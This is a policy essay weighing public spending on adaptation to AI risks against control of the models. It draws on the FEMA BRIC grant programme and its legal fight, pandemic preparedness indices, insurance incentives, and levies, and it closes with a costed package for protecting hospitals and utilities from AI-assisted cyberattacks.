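Adaptation and control are partly substitutes when both reduce the same expected loss. Suppose screening DNA orders would prevent $100 million of expected damage. If safeguards on AI models halved the chance of an attack, the same screening would prevent only $50 million. The marginal return on adaptation therefore falls as control improves. Attackers can easily bypass the safeguards on open-weight models such as GLM-5.3, so the return on adaptation to misuse is probably high at the moment.

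Adaptation and control compete less for money than their advocates might suggest, because companies pay for most controls on models, while defences such as disease surveillance need public funds. They do compete for lawmakers' time and for the few people who understand both AI and security. They conflict most directly over access, since a rule that keeps a model from criminals can also keep it from a hospital's security staff.

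Adaptation can do little against a sudden and lasting loss of control. It also does little when a defence takes years to build and the AI ability it guards against is months away, unless somebody started early. Biological weapons are a mixed case. Vaccines and factories are slow to build, but Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker with a helpful AI model still needs materials, equipment and hands-on skill, so governments can add obstacles such as DNA screening much sooner.

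No evidence supports a particular percentage for adaptation. For misuse of abilities that are already spreading, most new funding should probably go to defences outside the AI companies. For loss of control, most of it should probably go to the companies' own precautions and to people who can check them. The overall split then depends on how likely a loss of control is, and Amodei disagrees widely with Kapoor and Narayanan about that.

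## What has moved money into preparedness, and could it work for AI?

A government that decides to spend more on defences may still fail to spend the money, or may cancel the funding a few years later. Governments have tried several ways to prevent this in other fields, each addressing a different cause of underfunding. Some could be adapted for AI, though the speed of AI progress makes most of them less effective.

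### Reserving a share of the budget

A set-aside automatically puts part of what lawmakers spend on each disaster toward preparedness, so they don't have to vote for it in quiet years. This addresses both fading attention and emergency budget rules.

A 2018 US law let the president set aside money for preparedness after each major disaster, equal to 6% of federal disaster grants. From 2020, FEMA awarded this money through Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), a grant competition for states, tribes and local governments. Congress added $200 million a year for 2022 to 2026.

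BRIC offered about $1.2 billion a year in its first four rounds. Between 2010 and 2018, FEMA had awarded only about $150 million a year in mitigation grants outside its two main post-disaster programmes. Applicants wanted far more than BRIC had to give, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026):

| Round | Offered | Requested | Legally committed by March 2026 |
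|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $500 million | $3.1 billion | $251 million |
| 2021 | $1.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $364 million |
| 2022 | $2.3 billion | $3.6 billion | $359 million |
| 2023 | $1.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $39 million |

Little of the money had reached projects such as culverts or levees. By March 2025 FEMA had paid out $62 million, about 1.3% of what Congress had made available, and had closed out 37 projects, according to Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026). FEMA typically took seven to nine months to review an application and award the money. Another 700 applications, worth $2.2 billion, were still waiting for a decision.

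#### The cancellation

On 4 April 2025 FEMA announced that it was ending BRIC and would return undistributed money to the disaster relief fund or the Treasury. Its June accounts showed about $4.1 billion leaving the set-aside. Twenty states sued in July, and in August a federal judge, Richard Stearns, barred FEMA from spending BRIC's money on anything else.

On 11 December, Stearns (2025) ruled in *Memorandum and Order on Cross-Motions for Summary Judgment* that the cancellation was unlawful. Congress had forbidden FEMA to cut its main functions substantially without a new law, and BRIC was its largest programme of this kind. Congress had also banned FEMA from moving money between grant programmes and required it to offer each state a minimum amount every year.

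FEMA still didn't reopen the programme, so the states went back to court. In March 2026, Judge Stearns gave FEMA 21 days to invite new applications, though he accepted that layoffs and a budget freeze explained some of the delay (Stearns, 2026, *Order to Enforce the Court's Summary Judgment Order*). FEMA opened a $1 billion funding round on 25 March (Angueira, 2026, *FEMA complies with court order to resume major disaster preparedness grant program*).

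The 6% rule did little to save BRIC. Under the law, the president "may" set the money aside but doesn't have to, and as of April 2026 nobody had added any since March 2025. The court protected the money already in the account, which still held about $5.1 billion, but didn't order FEMA to keep adding to it. Stearns also left FEMA free to reject individual projects, and the Congressional Research Service notes that FEMA could still replace BRIC with a different programme.

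Preparedness usually lacks an organised lobby, but BRIC created one by giving states grants they stood to lose. A set-aside that pays for a federal agency's own work would have had no such lobby.

#### A set-aside for AI

Congress or a parliament could set aside, say, 2% of public spending on AI systems to protect the services that use them. The BRIC case suggests that the law should use "must" instead of "may", set a yearly minimum, and send the money to hospitals and local governments that would fight to keep it.

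A fund run like BRIC would often be too slow for AI, still reviewing applications when a new hacking ability became available to everyone. On one estimate, the best open-weight model matches the public leaders after about three months, while FEMA took seven to nine months just to review and award a grant. To move faster, officials would have to approve a list of standard purchases beforehand, such as replacing a hospital's unsupported software. Disaster officials may get something similar. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Government watchdog dings FEMA for staff reductions and lack of planning*, a House committee passed a FEMA reform bill in September 2025 with sections on preapproved mitigation plans and faster applications.

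Agencies could also relabel ordinary computer maintenance as AI defence. That would be harmless if the maintenance was useful, but total spending on such defence might not rise.

### Scores, drills and stress tests

If voters neglect preparedness because they can't judge it, the obvious remedy is to publish a measure of it, though this helps only if it measures the right thing. In a worked example of Mani and Mukand's model, luck made the more important of two goods four times as noisy as the other, and the incumbent put four-fifths of the effort into the less important one. A published test that made both goods equally easy to judge would lead the incumbent to split the effort evenly, raising voters' benefit from 0.32 to 0.5.

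#### Did health-security scores predict anything?

The best-known attempt to measure preparedness is the Global Health Security (GHS) Index, first published in October 2019, a few weeks before COVID-19 appeared. It scores countries on prevention, early detection, response, health systems, compliance with international norms, and risk environment. The World Health Organization also runs Joint External Evaluations, in which outside experts and a country's officials jointly score its capabilities.

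The GHS Index ranked the United States first, which looked badly wrong early in the pandemic. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared both measures with countries' deaths up to July 2020. The two scores correlated strongly with each other (0.82) but only weakly with deaths. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among major EU countries and Britain, higher scores at first went with *higher* death rates (a correlation of 0.52). The relationship had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55).

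Part of the early result came from counting, because a country that tests widely and registers deaths properly reports more COVID-19 deaths than one that does neither. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for this. Three hundred days after a country's first case, a 10% higher GHS score went with about 3% more *reported* deaths per person. After an adjustment for incomplete counting, it went with 7% fewer deaths, and after a further adjustment for age, since older populations suffer more from COVID-19, with 10% fewer. Only the last figure was on the edge of statistical significance. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, made similar corrections and also found that better scores went with fewer deaths. Some of these researchers work for the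 Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps to produce the index.

Other studies offer less support for the scores. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022), in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, covered 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and rates of infection or fatality. Trust in government and in other people predicted infection rates better. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases* found that the WHO scores had limited power to predict COVID-19 outcomes in 96 countries.

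Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) offer a reason for the disagreement in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. They compared the 2021 GHS scores of 59 countries with excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number predicted from earlier years. Countries with higher scores tended to have fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the link mostly vanished among rich countries and among emerging economies, taken separately. This suggests that the index mainly separates rich, stable countries from poorer ones.

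Splitting 59 countries into two groups leaves few in each, so the comparison could miss a modest effect. The 2021 scores may also reflect what countries did after the pandemic began. Still, the two parts of the index that did predict fewer deaths in 2021 were early detection, which a government can buy, and the risk environment, which it mostly can't.

So the scores had some predictive value, but they would give a finance minister little help in choosing between a laboratory and a stockpile. The Pandemic Fund's *Global Health Security and the Elusive Economic Lens*, by an advisory council whose members include drug companies and an insurer, similarly argues that countries can list their gaps, but finance ministries have no trusted way to compare the returns from filling them. None of these studies tested whether a bad score brought a country more money, which the visibility argument depends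 on.

#### Tests with consequences

An exercise tests what people do rather than what they have on paper. In October 2016 Britain ran Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic, and found that its plans could not cope with a severe one. The government did not publish the report on the exercise until October 2020, seven months after the first lockdown began, so until then voters had little chance to reward or punish ministers for the result.

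In the American bank stress tests of 2009, the Federal Reserve tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deep recession, published the results for each bank, and told ten of them to raise about $75 billion in total. The Treasury stood ready to supply whatever they couldn't raise from investors. Publishing the results mattered, but so did the Federal Reserve's power to make banks raise capital and the Treasury's commitment to cover any shortfall.

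For AI, governments could publish three figures for each sector, such as hospitals or water companies: how long organisations take to install a critical security fix, what share of systems have moved to post-quantum encryption, and how long break-ins go undiscovered. All three measure what defenders did, so they avoid part of the problem with the GHS Index.

The choice of statistic matters because attackers look for the slowest target. If nine hospitals install a repair in five days and the tenth takes 200, the median is five days and the mean is 24.5. Neither figure is useful to a patient of the tenth hospital, and Britain's 70% figure for post-quantum traffic has the same flaw. The share of hospitals still without the repair after 30 days would be a better measure.

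Publishing names would also show attackers which organisations are vulnerable. Regulators could publish sector totals and withhold the names, as long as they can force organisations that are slow to patch to act. The EU already requires its most important financial firms to undergo a simulated attack at least every three years, and hospitals could face a simpler version. Governments may fight over the definitions, as they did over the COP30 adaptation indicators, though patching times are far easier to define than climate resilience.

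### An outside committee

Independent scrutiny can help voters who can't interpret a patching statistic, because they might still notice when a respected committee calls the government unprepared.

Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 created the Climate Change Committee, which reports to Parliament on adaptation every two years. Ministers have to reply. The committee's 2023 report described a lost decade. The government published a new national adaptation programme that summer, and in 2024 the committee judged that the programme fell far short. In April 2025 the committee assessed delivery on 46 outcomes, from flood protection to the resilience of hospitals, and rated none of them good.

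The same committee advises on emissions under the same Act, which makes the comparison with adaptation unusually fair. For emissions, the Act sets a long-term target and requires legally binding five-year limits, and ministers who miss them can be taken to court. For adaptation, it requires a risk assessment and a programme every five years but sets no level of protection that the programme must reach. British emissions have roughly halved since 1990, partly because coal was cheap to replace, so the binding limits don't explain the whole fall. But the adaptation record suggests that scrutiny without an enforceable standard changes plans more readily than spending.

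An AI committee could copy this approach cheaply, reporting each year on whether hospitals, power companies and laboratories are keeping up with what current AI models can do. The *International AI Safety Report* already reviews the science for governments, but it doesn't grade any country's defences.

Ministers can ignore such a committee's advice, as they have with the British one. Parliament could make this harder by requiring ministers either to fund a recommendation or to publish their reasons for rejecting it, with an estimate of the harm they expect as a result. An AI committee would also need members who understand the newest models, and many of those people work for the companies that sell them.

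### Insurance and aid with conditions

Charity hazard and split responsibility both arise because somebody else pays for the damage. Conditions are meant to make protection financially worthwhile for the person or town that has to provide it.

The US flood insurance programme rewards preparedness through its Community Rating System. Towns that go beyond the minimum rules earn their residents discounts of up to 45% on premiums. One way to earn points is to inspect and clear storm drains, so work that voters almost never notice can lower their household bills. About 1,500 of the more than 22,000 communities in the programme take part, and they hold most of its policies. The scheme does least for small towns with few insured homes, because they have less to gain from the discount.

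Britain's Flood Re shows the risk of prices that don't reward preparation. The pool, supported by a levy on the insurance industry, lets insurers offer affordable cover to homes at high risk of flooding. Its prices depend on a home's council tax band, not its flood risk, so an owner who fits flood doors pays the same to the pool as one who doesn't. The scheme does exclude homes built since 2009, which avoids subsidising new building on flood plains, and it lets insurers offer owners up to £10,000 to make their homes more flood-resistant when they rebuild after a flood.

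Fan and colleagues suggest that pandemic insurance could offer lower premiums to countries that invest in prevention. But the COVID-19 research suggests that nobody can measure readiness well enough to price it, in which case a small discount would not change much.

Relief can carry conditions too. Return to the town that could spend $1 million on a culvert and save $3 million in road repairs. Suppose it expects $10 million of repairs without the culvert and $7 million with it:

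| Rule | Town's repair bill without the culvert | Bill with it | Town's saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every town pays 25% | $2.5 million | $1.75 million | $0.75 million |
| Prepared towns pay 15%, others 35% | $3.5 million | $1.05 million | $2.45 million |

The town loses money on the culvert under the first rule and gains $1.45 million under the second. After a flood, however, a president would have to publicly charge an unprepared town more than twice the share its prepared neighbour pays. A town that expects the federal government to waive its share will also ignore the condition.

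A rescue without conditions has already set a precedent for AI. After a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to the company so that it could keep paying its suppliers. The guarantee probably saved many small firms, but it also gave other large manufacturers reason to expect the same help. A government could announce in advance that it will give such help only to companies that met a published security standard. The promise would be more believable if an independent body decided who qualified, since ministers would find it hard to let a big employer fail.

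Private cyber insurers can attach conditions more easily, and many already ask about precautions such as backups and staff logins. AI makes their business harder because many customers can suffer losses at the same time. The October 2026 PHP flaws exposed most of the web at once, whereas a fire in one factory doesn't make a fire in another more likely. An insurer facing thousands of simultaneous claims will exclude such events, charge high premiums or want the state to cover the worst losses, and state cover brings back charity hazard.

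### Benefits that people can feel

Telling people about the returns on preparedness changes their minds only a little. When Bechtel and Mannino gave Americans a dramatic example, they shifted about 5% of a hypothetical budget to preparedness. Paying people may work better, since American voters rewarded relief that went to individuals but not relief for whole communities.

Ordinary public works can save households money every year, whether or not there is a flood. BRIC, for example, was due to give nearly $100 million to levee projects around Aberdeen and Hoquiam in Washington State. Besides preventing floods, the levees would remove official floodplain designations and ease the requirement to buy flood insurance, according to The Daily World's *Judge rules BRIC program cut unlawfully* (2025).

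This incentive is clever, but families who drop their insurance have no cover if a storm overtops the levee, and others may build behind it because the area now counts as safe. Burby calls the second problem the "safe development paradox". Lower premiums would be a better reward than letting families go without insurance.

The closest AI equivalent is a British rule on fraud. Since October 2024, banks and payment firms have had to refund most customers who are tricked into paying a criminal, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. The rule gives victims a benefit they understand without adding to the government's budget, and it gives both firms a reason to prevent scams, including those that use cloned voices.

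The rule may lead some customers to take less care, so it lets firms charge a small excess and refuse claims from people who were grossly negligent. It also relies on a bank standing between the criminal and the money, and no such firm stands between an attacker and a water company's pumps.

Publicity is cheaper but less reliable. Bernardi and colleagues attribute part of the fall in pedestrian deaths in Britain to road safety campaigns and speed limits. Drivers could act on those campaigns themselves. A campaign about cloned voices could work the same way, by persuading families to agree on a password. A campaign about post-quantum encryption would lack that advantage, because the public can't do anything about the problem.

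### Early access and levies

Some remedies use control at the source to provide time or money for adaptation. They address the problem that AI companies keep the revenue from a model while others bear much of the harm.

#### Time

Software security has long had a working version of this bargain. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the manufacturer privately and agrees not to publish it for a fixed time, often 90 days. Google's flaw-hunting team, Project Zero, helped to make that period standard and publishes the details when the time runs out, even if the manufacturer hasn't finished the repair. The secrecy gives defenders time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it from the researcher, and the deadline presses them to use that time.

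Early access to models has only the first half of this design. The defenders who got Anthropic's Mythos model first had no deadline for repairing the flaws they found. A law could require developers to give vetted defenders any model that passes a set level of hacking skill 90 days before its general release. Defenders who accept early access would have to report how many of the flaws they found remain unrepaired when the 90 days end.

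The rule would have to cover the firms that maintain software for hospitals and councils, because those bodies can't use a frontier model themselves. Vetting more defenders makes a leak more likely, though, while a short list favours large technology companies. The bigger weakness is that a Chinese developer of open-weight models can release a similar model during the 90 days. The period therefore needs to end early if an equivalent open model appears, because otherwise it would only keep defenders from the best tools.

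#### Money

The United States taxes oil to pay for oil spills. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989, Congress began collecting a few cents on each barrel for a fund that pays for cleanup when the polluter can't or won't. The industry therefore pays for a harm it creates before anyone knows which company will cause the next spill. But the tax expired as scheduled at the end of 1994, and oil companies did not pay it again until 2006.

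A levy on AI developers set at 0.1% of American investment in advanced AI would raise $300 million a year, assuming that investment is $300 billion a year. That is about 55 times the £4 million that Britain's first systemic safety grants cost. The levy would also give defenders an income that doesn't depend on the year's news coverage.

Two problems would remain even if Congress passed the levy. Developers outside the country wouldn't pay it, though they produce the strongest open-weight models. And if the levy raised $300 million, the government might cut its existing spending on cyber defence by a similar amount, leaving defenders no better off. A rule against cutting existing budgets would help if someone enforced it, which the BRIC case suggests might require going to court.

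A voluntary fund avoids the politics of imposing a levy. The OpenAI Foundation's pledge could exceed what any plausible levy would raise, depending on how much of it goes to resilience. But the foundation chooses what to fund, and OpenAI's own models are among the things people need protection from.

### Too much of the wrong resilience

Even when governments fund preparedness, they can spend the money badly. Big projects are easier to announce than small repairs, and large organisations write better grant applications. In BRIC's revived round, $757 million of the $1 billion goes to a national competition for projects of up to $20 million each, while $81 million pays for adopting and enforcing building codes (Cal OES's *FEMA Announces 1 Billion in Federal Funding to Help States Mitigate Impact*). In Davlasheridze's study, effective code enforcement was associated with lower hurricane losses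 and levees were not, though enforcement is cheap enough that the smaller sum may be about right.

Grant rules can also steer money away from harms that don't damage buildings. Between 2018 and 2024, forecasts predicted dangerous heat at least once in 97% of counties in the contiguous United States. Yet fewer than 1% of funded BRIC projects mainly addressed extreme heat, according to HSToday's *GAO FEMA aid gaps highlight debate over agency's role in extreme heat*. Applicants may have had little interest in such projects or found their benefits hard to prove.

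FEMA guards against waste by requiring projects to pass a benefit-cost test to qualify for its main mitigation grants, according to GAO. The test rules out a sea wall that protects an empty beach, but it can't rank projects whose benefits nobody knows how to value, which may be one reason heat projects get so little money. An AI fund would face this problem immediately, because there is no record of losses from attacks that haven't happened yet. It would probably spend more on things that are easy to count, such as staff trained to spot fake videos, and less on replacing the ageing software in a county's water system.

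Governments can also use resilience as an excuse to hand off responsibility without funding it. In late October 2026 FEMA offered $400 million to reduce flooding and awarded nearly $900 million for recovery and mitigation, while shifting more responsibility to local governments (Lawrence (2026), in *FEMA commits $1.3B to disaster recovery, resilience*). Some of that shift could be sensible, since local officials know their own drainage systems, but a town that gets the responsibility without the money is no more resilient than before.

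An AI developer that pays for scam-awareness classes could argue that society is adapting, so a rule on its models is unnecessary. Suppose the rule would prevent $100 million of harm and the classes prevent $30 million. If the classes persuade lawmakers to drop the rule, the public is $70 million worse off than with the rule alone, even though the company appears generous. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to control, partly because it could make it safer to release open models. But the same reasoning tempts developers to release the models first and leave others to adapt.

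One practical safeguard is to make defences a condition of release. A company that says hospitals are ready for its open-weight hacking model should have to support that claim with independently measured figures on the hospitals' patching.

### A sample package

Suppose a country about the size of Britain wanted to try the better parts of these remedies on one problem, AI-assisted attacks on hospitals, local councils and utilities. The costs below are rough estimates based on assumptions about pay and numbers, not suppliers' quotes.

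| Measure | What it buys | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Published patching and migration figures, with one national exercise | 20 staff at £100,000 each, and £3 million for the exercise | £5 million |
| Independent committee reporting to Parliament | 20 staff at £100,000 each | £2 million |
| Team that uses early access on behalf of small organisations | 50 engineers at £150,000 each, and £7.5 million of computing | £15 million |
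| Repair grants from a preapproved list | 500 organisations at £100,000 each | £50 million |
| **Total** | | **£72 million** |

Parliament would pay for this through a set-aside or a levy with a fixed yearly minimum, and the fund would have to decide on each grant within 30 days. The early-access rule costs the government little, but it delays companies' sales and keeps useful models from other customers for up to 90 days. The table leaves out both effects.

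The total is 18 times the first round of British systemic safety grants, and less than the £100 million that Britain's AI Security Institute began with. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates the severity of cyberattacks, estimated that the attack on Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion. At £72 million a year, the package would pay for itself if it prevented one loss of that size every 26 years. That is encouraging, but the package does not protect car makers, and an attack on a group of hospitals would kill people as well as cause financial losses.

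The package doesn't address biological threats, for which advance vaccine capacity alone would cost many billions, and it would do nothing against an AI system that had escaped control. Its largest item also has the least certain benefit, because nobody knows how much safer £100,000 makes a hospital, or whether the hospital would have found the money anyway.

The government could measure the effect of the grants fairly cheaply. BRIC's applicants asked for more than three times what it offered, and this fund would probably have too many applicants as well. If so, officials could check which applications were sound and then draw the winners by lot. Two years later, they could compare repair times and break-ins at the winners and the losers.
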